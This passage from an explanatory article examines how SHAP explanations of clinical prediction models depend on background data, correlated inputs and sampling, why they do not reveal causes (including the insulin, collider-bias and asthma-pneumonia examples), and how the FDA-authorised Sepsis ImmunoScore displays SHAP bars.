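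The choice of method also affected what the model seemed to have learned about the population. Researchers often plot an input's SHAP values against its measured values to look for trends. With TreeSHAP, higher pulse pressure (the difference between systolic and diastolic pressure) was associated with a lower predicted risk of death, and both low and high counts of lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell, with a higher risk. Neither trend was clear with Eject.

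The comparison does not show which plot describes the model better. Eject's values depend on the order of the splits, so its weaker trends could come from how the trees are arranged. Changing each person's pulse pressure and rerunning the model would show directly how the output responds. However, systolic pressure was also an input, and raising pulse pressure while holding systolic pressure fixed means lowering diastolic pressure, so an apparent effect of pulse pressure may be due to diastolic pressure.

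### Equal weights, unequal bars

Interventional SHAP also depends on more than the model. Ter-Minassian and colleagues use a model of cardiovascular risk with two inputs:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂

Here x₁ is cholesterol relative to the recommended limit and x₂ is fasting blood sugar. The inputs have the same weight, so raising either by one unit raises the output by one. In the cohort, x₁ is spread evenly from −1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 3, so their averages are 0.5 and 1.5. A patient with 0 for both has an output of 0, compared with an average of 2. The SHAP values are

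φ₁ = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

φ₂ = 0 − 1.5 = −1.5

The bar for blood sugar is three times as long as the bar for cholesterol only because the patient is further from the cohort's average on blood sugar. If the hospital used a cohort with averages of 1.5 for cholesterol and 0.5 for blood sugar, the two bars would swap lengths.

For a linear model, only the averages of the background data affect the SHAP values, but for other models the spread matters too. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give the example f(x) = x₁² + x₂², where both inputs average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A patient at (0, 0) gets a SHAP value of −1 for the first input and −100 for the second, although both enter the formula in the same way. The researchers recommend choosing a background population that suits the clinical question.

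*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) proposes median-SHAP, which compares the patient with an actual person from the reference population instead of an average, though someone still has to choose the population.

The number of background cases also affects SHAP values. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recalculated SHAP values for a neural network using records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. When the number of background cases rose from 100 to 1,000, the total variance of the values over repeated calculations fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 23 to 3 for lactate. A hospital that draws a small new background sample for each calculation could therefore show a doctor noticeably different charts for the same patient.

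Researchers sometimes change the background data to make the results look more sensible. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) tested this on a mortality model. In the original background data, 8.8% of cases had the rarer outcome. Raising this to 50% changed the ranking of the inputs and removed most of the points that broke the general trend, such as those that went against the rise in predicted mortality with age. The paper treats the tidier plot as an improvement, but a point that breaks the trend may correctly describe how the model handles an unusual patient. The new background also changes what the SHAP values measure, because each patient is now compared with a group that has far more cases of the rarer outcome than a real ward would.

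### Rankings after resampling and retraining

A test that holds the model fixed can't show whether the same ranking would appear if the researchers had recruited slightly different patients. Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, using data from 1,961 Mexican adults with an average age of 62. Their logistic regression used 20 inputs to predict whether a person had a slow walk, a weak grip or poor balance. They refitted it 1,000 times, each time on a bootstrap sample (a random sample of the participants, drawn with replacement), and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value.

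| Input | Rank in the full sample | Range of ranks in 95% of refits |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Sex | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| Height | 3 | 2 to 6 |
| C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| BMI | 12 | 8 to 20 |

Age always ranked first, but the ranks of eight other inputs, including BMI, total cholesterol and diastolic pressure, spanned ten or more places. If a paper reported only the full-sample ranking, readers might discuss why BMI came 12th and not 8th, although it might easily have come last in another sample of similar people.

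In the same study, the rankings from 50 cross-validation models had an agreement of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks more reassuring than the bootstrap result, but each model trained on 90% of the participants, so the models shared most of their data. The bootstrap is a harder test and better represents what might happen with new participants.

Other studies also find that the top of a ranking is usually more stable than the rest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which is from outside medicine, retrained models with different random seeds and compared 190 pairs. For two kinds of tree ensemble, the sets of five top inputs had average overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76 (the number of shared inputs divided by the number that appear in either set). For a neural network, the average was only 0.38. Over all 47 inputs, the tree ensembles' rankings were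 less stable than a linear model's, mainly because many inputs had SHAP values near zero.

A long list of inputs can also be fairly stable. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) used SHAP values from boosted trees to choose 100 diagnosis codes for predicting opioid use disorder. The overlap score between lists from different bootstrap samples averaged 0.765, which means two lists typically shared about 87 codes. Lists chosen by an elastic net typically shared about 82.

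Refitting some models can change even which inputs rank highest. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, refitted small neural networks with only six inputs to data from the Framingham study of heart disease. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important inputs in one network but ranked at the bottom in some others. They also trained a network to keep its predictions close to those of the refitted networks. On data from 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network, but the two networks' SHAP values had a correlation of only 0.53. These are differences between models, and each SHAP chart may correctly describe its own model.

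### How correlated inputs share credit

Blood pressure illustrates why rankings change, because pulse pressure is exactly systolic minus diastolic pressure. Suppose one model's score is pulse pressure, and another's is systolic minus diastolic pressure. The two models give the same score to every real patient. Now suppose a patient has a pressure of 160/80 in a population that averages 130/75.

| | Systolic | Diastolic | Pulse pressure | Total |
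|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses pulse pressure | 0 | 0 | +25 | +25 |
| Model that uses the other two | +30 | −5 | 0 | +25 |

The data give no reason to prefer either model, so the choice between these charts depends on how the software fits the model. Only the total is the same in both charts. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues therefore also added up each participant's SHAP values within groups of related inputs, such as all the blood pressure measures.

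Grouped values can still mislead people about which measurements are worth taking, because a model can use a measurement that does not make its predictions more accurate. The blood pressure group had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.105, about a third of the 0.317 for age and sex. Yet adding blood pressure to a model that already had age, sex and body measurements did not improve its AUC, which went from 0.750 to 0.748. Some of age's influence was also counted outside the age and sex group, because another group included the product of BMI and age.

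Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues wanted a more stable explanation, so they explained a more strongly regularised model than the one that predicted best. This model spreads weight more evenly over correlated inputs and had almost the same AUC (0.749 instead of 0.751). The choice is reasonable for a study of which measurements predict poor function, but if a clinic installed the best-predicting model, the published SHAP values would describe a different one.

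Different algorithms share the credit differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula for gradient boosting with equally informative inputs that have a correlation of ρ. Whichever input the model splits on first gets more importance than the others, by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 5. In a random forest, the shares become equal as the number of trees grows. The derivation assumes that an input's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. The formula needed a correction to fit real boosted models. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%.

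The same paper applies this result to fairness audits. If a sensitive attribute and its proxy are strongly correlated, the auditor's conclusion can depend on the random seed.

### Using SHAP to improve a model of falls

SHAP values can be useful even if their exact order is uncertain. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used them to improve a Cox model, a standard regression model for the time until an event. The data covered 220,341 people aged 50 or over in and around Edinburgh, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year. The researchers trained a random survival forest, a tree ensemble for the same kind of data, and used its SHAP values to decide which inputs to drop from the Cox model, which needed curved effects and which pairs interacted.

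The C-index is the probability that, of two people, the one who falls first had the higher predicted risk. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means predictions are too extreme.

| | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 inputs, original Cox model | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 inputs, after SHAP-guided changes | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| All 409 inputs, original Cox model | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
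| All 409 inputs, after SHAP-guided changes | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

With 59 inputs, the improvement was small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007). The changes dropped 15 inputs and added interactions between age and each of stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). With all 409 inputs, the improvement in accuracy was larger, even though the revised model had fewer than a third as many parameters. This is good evidence that the forest's SHAP values contained useful information about which inputs predict falls.

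This result is weaker evidence that SHAP was essential. The original model with 409 inputs did slightly worse than the one with 59, and its low calibration slope suggests overfitting. Other ways of removing weak inputs might therefore also have helped. Padi and colleagues found that two older ranking methods identified important inputs about as well as SHAP did.

The recommendations also depended heavily on the details of the analysis. An earlier draft, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026), used a somewhat different cohort and outcome, and its method recommended 221 interactions. To find them, the method divided patients into groups, such as under and over 65, and tested whether an input's SHAP values differed between the groups. This test can detect an interaction where none exists. If strokes are more common among older patients, the SHAP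 values for stroke will differ between the age groups even in a model that gives stroke the same effect at every age.

The draft's rule for dropping inputs can also remove rare conditions that greatly raise a patient's risk. It dropped inputs with small average absolute SHAP values, including visual impairment, which Yan and colleagues think was probably too rare or too weak a predictor to score highly. Suppose one condition affects 1% of patients and raises their risk by 10 percentage points, while another affects half of patients and raises their risk by 1 point. In a linear model, the average absolute SHAP value is about 0.2 points for the rare condition and 0.5 for the common one. The rule would drop the rare condition first, although it adds ten times as much risk for a patient who has it.

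## Why a high SHAP value does not make an input a cause of illness

Yan and colleagues needed inputs that predict falls in order to improve their model, but a doctor who wants to prevent falls needs to know what causes them. A good predictor may not be a cause. Loop diuretics, for example, might predict falls because they lower blood pressure, or because the people who take them tend to have weak hearts. Changing the drug might prevent falls in the first case but not in the second. The data, the model and the SHAP values could be identical in both cases.

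### Changing the number and changing the patient

A patient's potassium level and the number entered into the model usually match, so people use one name for both. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat them as separate variables. They use the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, as opposed to observing that X happens to be x. For a set S of inputs, they show that

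E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the value function of interventional SHAP. Calculating it requires the model, the background data and the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the model's output. Janzing and colleagues point out that it requires no assumption about what causes what in the patient. The equation holds whether low potassium harms patients, protects them or has no effect.

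Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the right-hand side only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the better definition, because conditional SHAP can assign importance to an input the model does not use, as it did with BMI in the mortality model.

Treating a patient differs from changing a model's input because the doctor is trying to change the illness rather than the model's output, and the treatment may also change the patient's other features. An antibiotic that clears an infection may lower lactate, heart rate and temperature together, whereas entering a normal lactate value into the model leaves the other inputs unchanged.

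### An accurate model with misleading causes

Researchers know the true causes in a simulation because they choose them. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained XGBoost to diagnose kidney disease from four inputs. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new cases. The researchers then used TreeSHAP to explain the model.

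| Input | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important input; raises the predicted risk |
| Age | Raises the risk | Higher age lowers the predicted risk |
| High blood pressure | Raises the risk | Much more important than smoking |
| Smoking | Raises the risk by raising blood pressure | Least important input |

Insulin came first because of confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the input and the outcome. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but the model had no input for diabetes. Suppose that 20% of patients have diabetes, half of those take insulin, and nobody else does. Kidney disease affects 30% of people with diabetes and 10% of the rest, whether or not they take insulin. A model with insulin as its only input would correctly predict 30% for insulin users and about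 12% for everyone else. The average prediction is 14%, so insulin gets a SHAP value of +16 points for a patient who takes it. If that patient stopped taking insulin, the prediction would fall to about 12%, but the true risk would still be 30%, and the patient's diabetes would probably get worse.

The plot linked older age to a lower risk of kidney disease, the reverse of the true relationship, because the data included only hospital patients. In the simulation, age and kidney disease each make a hospital stay more likely. Suppose 20% of older people and 10% of younger people have kidney disease, and half of the people with the disease in each group are in hospital. Among people without it, 40% of the older group and 5% of the younger group are in hospital for other reasons. Then 24% of older hospital patients have kidney disease, compared with 53% of younger ones. Statisticians call this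 distortion collider bias. The model's lower predictions for older patients are correct in this hospital, and Carriero and colleagues note that age may be worth keeping as an input if the model will be used only on similar patients. But anyone who read the plot as showing the effect of ageing would get the direction wrong.

The low rank of smoking could mislead readers in the opposite way, by making a real cause look unimportant. Giving up smoking could still prevent kidney disease. Smoking ranks low because it affects the kidneys in this simulation only through blood pressure, so smoking status adds little to the predictions of a model that already includes blood pressure.

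A more transparent model would not solve these problems. Carriero and colleagues point out that people misread the coefficients of an ordinary regression in the same way, an error epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy". Even when researchers design a model to estimate the causal effect of one treatment, the necessary assumptions typically hold for that treatment at most, not for the other inputs.

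### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known clinical example predates SHAP and comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one method produced a readable rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

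Suppose one in ten of a hospital's pneumonia patients has asthma. The hospital gives these patients intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. Of the other patients, 10% die. A model with asthma as its only input predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma, compared with an average of 9.5%, so asthma gets a SHAP value of −4.5 percentage points. Both the prediction and the SHAP value are correct for patients who receive the usual care. If the hospital used the prediction to send patients with asthma home, 20% of them would die.

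Deleting asthma from the model would not be enough in this example. The model would then predict a 9.5% risk for everyone, less than half the risk a patient with asthma would face at home. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk without admission, but the data contain few untreated patients with asthma.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see that weight and change it. They assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk if pregnant women had also received especially aggressive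 treatment.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same research. It adds up a separate curve for each input and terms for a few pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these last two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care.

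Nobody used SHAP to make these discoveries, but it might have helped with the neural networks. If a model only adds up one term per input, its SHAP values contain the same information as its curves, so asthma would have had a negative bar. A doctor would still have had to notice that the bar looked wrong and find out why. Doctors can catch surprising patterns this way, but they would probably miss a pattern that also came from treatment but matched medical expectations.

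Caruana and colleagues' data also show how measurement habits can affect a model. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because the dataset used 0 when staff had not done the test or assumed the result was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. Ordering it could therefore raise a patient's predicted risk even if their condition stayed the same. Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients. No one had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes nearly all healthy adults, so for this model any recorded heart rate was a sign of abnormality.

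### Eligibility criteria as players

The eligibility criteria of clinical trials exclude many patients, for example because of a laboratory result. In a 2021 study of cancer trials in *Nature*, Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues asked which of these criteria matter, applying Shapley values directly to the question of what would happen if researchers changed them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), they used the records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer. Their software, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a trial by selecting the patients who meet a given set of criteria and comparing the survival of those who did and did not receive the drug.

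*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* (Ismail, Al-Zoubi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the players in this game are the eligibility criteria. The payoff is the hazard ratio for overall survival. This is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, so a lower ratio is better for the drug. Unlike SHAP, this calculation has no missing inputs to fill in, because the researchers can apply any combination of criteria to real patients.

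Liu and colleagues concluded that Shapley values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". Bilodeau and colleagues cite this sentence as an example of the mistake they warn against with their impossibility theorem. A Shapley value of zero does not show whether dropping a criterion would change a trial's result.

The theorem concerns inputs that can take many values, while a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. An invented trial with two criteria shows that the objection still holds for yes-or-no inputs.

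| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding criterion A first lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10, and adding it after criterion B raises the ratio by 0.10, so A's Shapley value is 0. The same is true of B. Yet if a trial applied both criteria, dropping either one would lower the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

Besides calculating Shapley values, Liu and colleagues simulated trials with different criteria and calculated the hazard ratio for each, according to The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021). Relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients on average and lowered the hazard ratio. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* gives the reduction as 0.05. The simulations directly test the relaxed criteria together, which largely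 answers the objection to the study's main recommendation. They do not establish that each criterion with a Shapley value near zero has no effect by itself. Testing that would require removing the criterion from the trial's actual list and recalculating the hazard ratio.

The simulated trials also have the usual problem of observational data, which is that doctors chose who received the drug. Changing the written criteria may not change who enrols. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) suggests that doctors may favour younger and healthier patients whatever the criteria allow. The *TRIALMAP* project (2026) imitated 15 cancer trials and found that the original criteria admitted only 18% to 43% of real patients. Some, but apparently not all, of the relaxed designs preserved the estimated treatment effect, which is a good reason to test each design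 directly.

### How clinical papers word their findings

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub, gives the example of a hypothetical model that warns of sepsis and an explanation that ranks low blood pressure first. A clinician, used to turning findings into a story about the patient, will naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the pressure. This may be true, but, as the post notes, the explanation shows only that the model used the blood pressure.

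Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this distinction carefully in *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models that predict whether part of an inflamed gallbladder has died, which doctors usually miss before surgery. In one study, researchers trained XGBoost on data from 897 patients, and SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium as an important input. It was present in 87.7% of patients with gangrene and 48.1% of the others. Wang and colleagues call this input a "model-associated predictor" and not a novel risk factor.

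The paper lists several other possible explanations for the association. Sicker patients may have both more gangrene and lower potassium or sodium. Treatment before the blood test, such as fluids or drugs, could change the levels. The hospital may have its own measurement habits, or staff may have taken the blood after the gangrene began, in which case the low levels could be a consequence of it. The study also included only patients who had their gallbladders removed, so selection could have distorted the association, as it did for age in the kidney simulation. These possibilities don't make the input less useful for spotting gangrene, but they mean that correcting a patient's potassium might not prevent it.

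In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted whether each of 7,773 egg retrieval cycles at a Chinese fertility clinic would lead to a live birth. The woman's age had the largest average absolute SHAP value, 0.494, followed by embryo quality with 0.451. In a section headed "Interpretability versus causality", they too warn that these values measure associations within the model and do not show that changing an input would change the chance of a birth.

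Fu and colleagues are less careful in their wording elsewhere in the paper. They promise "actionable insights" in the methods section, and in the discussion they say that maternal age "exerted a greater impact on patient-specific outcome variability" than embryo quality. Age surely affects fertility, but the comparison is unreliable because, as they acknowledge, younger women tend to produce better embryos. Some of the effect of age therefore probably appears in the bar for embryo quality, just as the effect of smoking appeared under blood pressure.

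The clinic also cannot change embryo quality separately, because the five quality grades combine the number of embryos transferred with the number that are high quality. Grade 3 means one high-quality embryo, and grade 4 means two embryos, one of them high quality. The two grades have almost the same average SHAP values, +0.24 and +0.25, but these do not show that adding a second, poorer embryo makes no difference, because the number of embryos is a separate input with its own SHAP value. Changing the grade from 3 to 4 while leaving the number at one would describe an impossible transfer.

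Two papers show that a caveat in one section may not prevent causal language in another, though two papers are too few to show how often researchers describe SHAP results in causal terms. AbuBaha, Aldwaik and colleagues (2026) state early in *Causal AI in Cardiac Arrhythmia* that SHAP results are associations, not "validated interventional effects".

### Building causal knowledge into Shapley values

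Two variants of Shapley values use a causal graph, a diagram in which the analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2019, keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. If smoking raises blood pressure, smoking is always added first and gets credit for whatever it reveals about blood pressure.

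In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead. They ask what the model's average output would be if someone set the known features in the patients themselves and any effects on other features followed. They call this version "causal" because "interventional" already referred to interventions on the model's inputs. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe both variants as restricting the order of arrival, but *Causal Shapley Values* shows that the restriction is unnecessary, because the new value function can include causal knowledge by itself. An analyst can also combine this function with restricted orders.

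The earlier two-input model, which uses finding L and ignores the correlated finding B, shows how much SHAP values depend on the graph. For a patient with both findings, the possible graphs give these values, in percentage points.

| Assumed graph | Causal: L | Causal: B | Asymmetric: L | Asymmetric: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B causes L | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| L causes B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

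If B causes L, giving a random patient B raises the chance of L to 90% and the average prediction from 20% to 28%. Causal Shapley values average this 8-point rise with the 0 points that B adds when L is already known, so B gets 4 points. Asymmetric values use only the order with B first, so B gets all 8. If L causes B, giving someone B changes neither L nor the prediction, so B gets nothing. In the last row, neither finding causes the other, so the asymmetric method allows both orders, and B still gets credit for its correlation with L.

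All three graphs fit the same data on L and B equally well. An analyst who chose the wrong one would still get a chart that added up correctly and showed no sign of the mistake. Ter-Minassian and colleagues warn that these methods may "force" an explanation to fit the assumed causal story. They report that causal Shapley values are less sensitive to errors in the graph, while asymmetric values suit data with a natural order, such as measurements over time. Causal values are also less sensitive in this example, where the choice of graph changes B's causal value by up to 4 points and its asymmetric value by up to 8.

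Even with the right graph, both methods explain the model's prediction, not the illness. The model in the insulin example has only one input, so there are no orders to restrict and no other inputs for insulin to affect. Both methods therefore give insulin +16 points, although stopping it would not lower anyone's risk of kidney disease. Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend causal variants for justifying clinical decisions, but only if the model predicts well and doctors know enough to draw the graph. They also call for more work on explaining models that are themselves causal. For insulin, such a model would have to estimate each patient's risk with and without the drug, which would require data on diabetes or a randomised trial.

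## A sepsis test that displays SHAP values, and experiments with clinicians

In April 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test that shows clinicians a SHAP chart with each patient's result. The test, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, assesses whether a patient has sepsis or is likely to develop it within 24 hours. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can improve the outcome.

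*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes the ImmunoScore as the first AI tool for sepsis to get FDA authorisation. A clinician who suspects a serious infection orders it like a laboratory test, along with a blood culture, and gets one result. The Bayesian Health system, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, instead monitors patients continuously, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

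According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces, the test uses a random forest of 1,000 trees that Prenosis trained on 2,366 patients. A logistic regression then converts the forest's output into a score from 0 to 100, a step called Platt calibration. The model has 22 inputs, including age, blood pressure, respiratory rate and blood test results. Twelve are required, and if any of the other ten is missing, the software imputes it (estimates it from the patient's other measurements). Lactate, which has the longest bar in the small model's chart, is one of these ten.

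The score places each patient in one of four categories. Prenosis checked these categories on 698 patients from three hospitals that had not supplied training data.

| Category | Score | Wording on the result | Patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 3.0% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | Sepsis possible | 12.7% |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | Sepsis likely | 36.6% |
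| Very high | 87.2 and above | Sepsis very likely | 69.7% |

The AUC for these patients was 0.81. A later study of 6,027 patients, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026), found an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for SOFA, a standard score of organ damage. These results are good evidence that the score predicts sepsis, but they provide no evidence about whether the bars correctly describe how the model calculates the score.

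### What the bars are measured from

Each patient's chart starts from the average score in the training data. That average should be about 32, because Platt calibration makes the average score match the share of training patients with sepsis, which was 32.2%. All these patients had a suspected infection, so the chart compares each patient with other people who might have sepsis, not with healthy people.

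This can produce a confusing chart, because the High category starts at 30.6, slightly below the average score. For a patient with a score of 31, the screen would show sepsis as likely, but the bars that lower the score would slightly outweigh those that raise it. Both parts of the screen would be correct, since the category depends on a fixed threshold and the bars on the average patient.

The bars also do not measure percentage points of risk. The FDA warns that the score is not the probability of sepsis, and that a score of 50 corresponds to a probability below 50%. Among validation patients, 41% of those with scores between about 50 and 67 had sepsis, as did 42% of those with scores between about 67 and 87. A 20-point bar could account for the whole difference in score between a patient in the lower range and one in the higher range, although sepsis was almost equally common in both ranges.

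### One hundred random rounds

The software estimates the SHAP values from 100 rounds of random sampling because, according to the FDA summary, exact values are difficult to compute. TreeSHAP could quickly compute exact values for the forest, but not for the final score, because Platt calibration converts the forest's output nonlinearly. Bhargava and colleagues specify that the values are interventional.

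The sampling uses a fixed seed, so the software makes the same random choices every time, and a clinician who reopens a result will see the same chart. The fixed seed makes the sampling error the same each time but does not reduce it.

In the small model of lactate and blood pressure, this error can reverse the order of the two inputs. For the patient with both findings, the exact SHAP values are 12.5 points for lactate and 10 for pressure. If each round draws one order of arrival and one background patient and uses them for both inputs, the estimate for lactate has a standard error of 1.4 points after 100 rounds. About one random seed in eight would give pressure the longer bar, and clinicians at a hospital whose software used such a seed would see the wrong order every time they opened this patient's chart.

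The size of the error in the ImmunoScore depends on how much an input's contribution varies between rounds. The error matters most when two bars have similar lengths, or when a bar is so close to zero that the estimate could have the wrong sign.

### A high white cell count that lowers the score

The FDA summary includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92, in the very high category. The result time is half an hour before the order time, so the screen is probably a mock-up.

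| Listed as increasing risk | Listed as decreasing risk |
|---|---|
| Respiratory rate, 63 breaths a minute | Platelets, 423 |
| Systolic blood pressure, 77 | Creatinine, 0.85 |
| Procalcitonin, 5.47 | Age, 56 |
| Sodium, 150 | White cell count, 11.5 |
| Temperature, 39.9 °C | |
| C-reactive protein, 217 | |
| Chloride, 117 | |

Surprisingly, the screen lists the white cell count among the inputs that decrease the risk of sepsis. White cells fight infection, and the count of 11.5 billion per litre is slightly above the usual range. The screen apparently marks it as abnormal, with the same symbol that it puts beside the dangerously low blood pressure.

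If the estimate is accurate, a clinician can conclude that this count lowered the patient's score, on average, compared with the training patients. This may be because a count of 11.5 is unremarkable, or even low, among people with suspected infections. Neutrophils and lymphocytes, which are types of white cell, have their own inputs, so SHAP may attribute some of the effect of a high count to them. The bar may also be so short that its sign is due to sampling error. Across the validation patients, the white cell count had the smallest total SHAP value of the 22 inputs, averaging about 0.4 points per patient compared with nearly 4 for procalcitonin.

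The clinician can't conclude that the count is evidence against an infection. The bar also doesn't show whether a count of 8 would have produced a higher or lower score. Prenosis could answer that question by rerunning the model with different counts.

The FDA explains in a note to the sample screen that clinically abnormal values may contribute little because other inputs contribute more. This would explain a short bar on the left of the table, but not why an abnormal value is on the right.

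The screen's headings make a causal reading more likely because they refer to parameters that increase or decrease the "risk of sepsis", although the bars show contributions to the score. Elsewhere in the summary, the FDA states that the bars explain only the calculation and do not indicate an input's "clinical or biological significance". Bhargava and colleagues, however, write that the tool identifies patient assessments that are "causally related to sepsis". They chose inputs that reflect the biology of critical illness, but the SHAP values cannot show which of them are causes. Platelets, bilirubin and creatinine are part of the definition of organ damage used to diagnose sepsis, so an abnormal result may raise the score because it helps the patient meet that definition.

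A patient's respiratory rate can change without changing the input, because the software uses the highest rate from the previous six hours. In the sample, staff recorded the rate of 63 more than four hours before the order. If the patient's breathing had since returned to normal, the input would still have been 63. The screen displays the time of each measurement, which helps clinicians notice when a value is old. The FDA specifies that the test is not for monitoring a patient's response to treatment.

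### Credit for a measurement nobody made

The sample patient has no albumin result. The software would have imputed one and given it to the forest, which handles imputed and measured values the same way, so albumin can still receive a SHAP value. Bhargava and colleagues plot SHAP values for imputed inputs as grey dots in their chart of the training patients.

The correct SHAP values depend on whether the software that fills in missing findings counts as part of the model. Suppose a hospital uses the earlier two-input model, which relies on finding L and ignores finding B. A patient has B but has not been tested for L, so the hospital's software fills in L to match B. The model receives "L present" and returns a risk of 30%, which is 10 points above the average. SHAP gives all 10 points to L and none to B. This is correct for the model alone, but the software as a whole relies entirely on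 B, the only finding anyone has observed. If B had been absent, the software would have filled in L as absent, and the risk would have been 10%.

The ImmunoScore's sample screen lists albumin as unavailable, not among the inputs that raise or lower the risk. This is sensible, because a bar for albumin might suggest that someone had measured it. But if the screen omits the bar, the remaining bars no longer add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk. In the two-input example, the chart would be empty even though the patient's risk was 10 points above average.

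Imputation is common with this test. In the data that Prenosis used to study it, 697 of 1,002 patients had at least one imputed input. For the other 305, who had complete data, Prenosis replaced all ten optional measurements with imputed values. This changed the risk category of 83 patients, lowering it for 76. In the low category, the share of patients with sepsis rose from 2.6% to 7.2%.

The FDA accepted these results because the categories still met its criteria under this extreme test. The test examined scores and categories, not SHAP values, but it shows that an unmeasured input can greatly affect a patient's result. A chart based on the imputed value cannot show how the real measurement would have affected that result.

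### Reproducible under noise

According to the FDA summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, Prenosis did test whether each input's SHAP value stayed similar across altered copies of a patient's data. The company made 200 copies of each validation patient's data and added random noise to the measurements, within accepted limits of measurement error such as 10% for creatinine and 1 °C for temperature.

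It measured this with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form, this is

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from noise)

An ICC of 0.90 means that noise accounts for a tenth of the variation in an input's SHAP values. Prenosis required an ICC above 0.90 for the ten most important inputs and above 0.75 for the others, and allowed none below 0.50. Every input met its target except temperature, whose ICC was between 0.50 and 0.75. The company attributed this to how noisy the temperature readings were.

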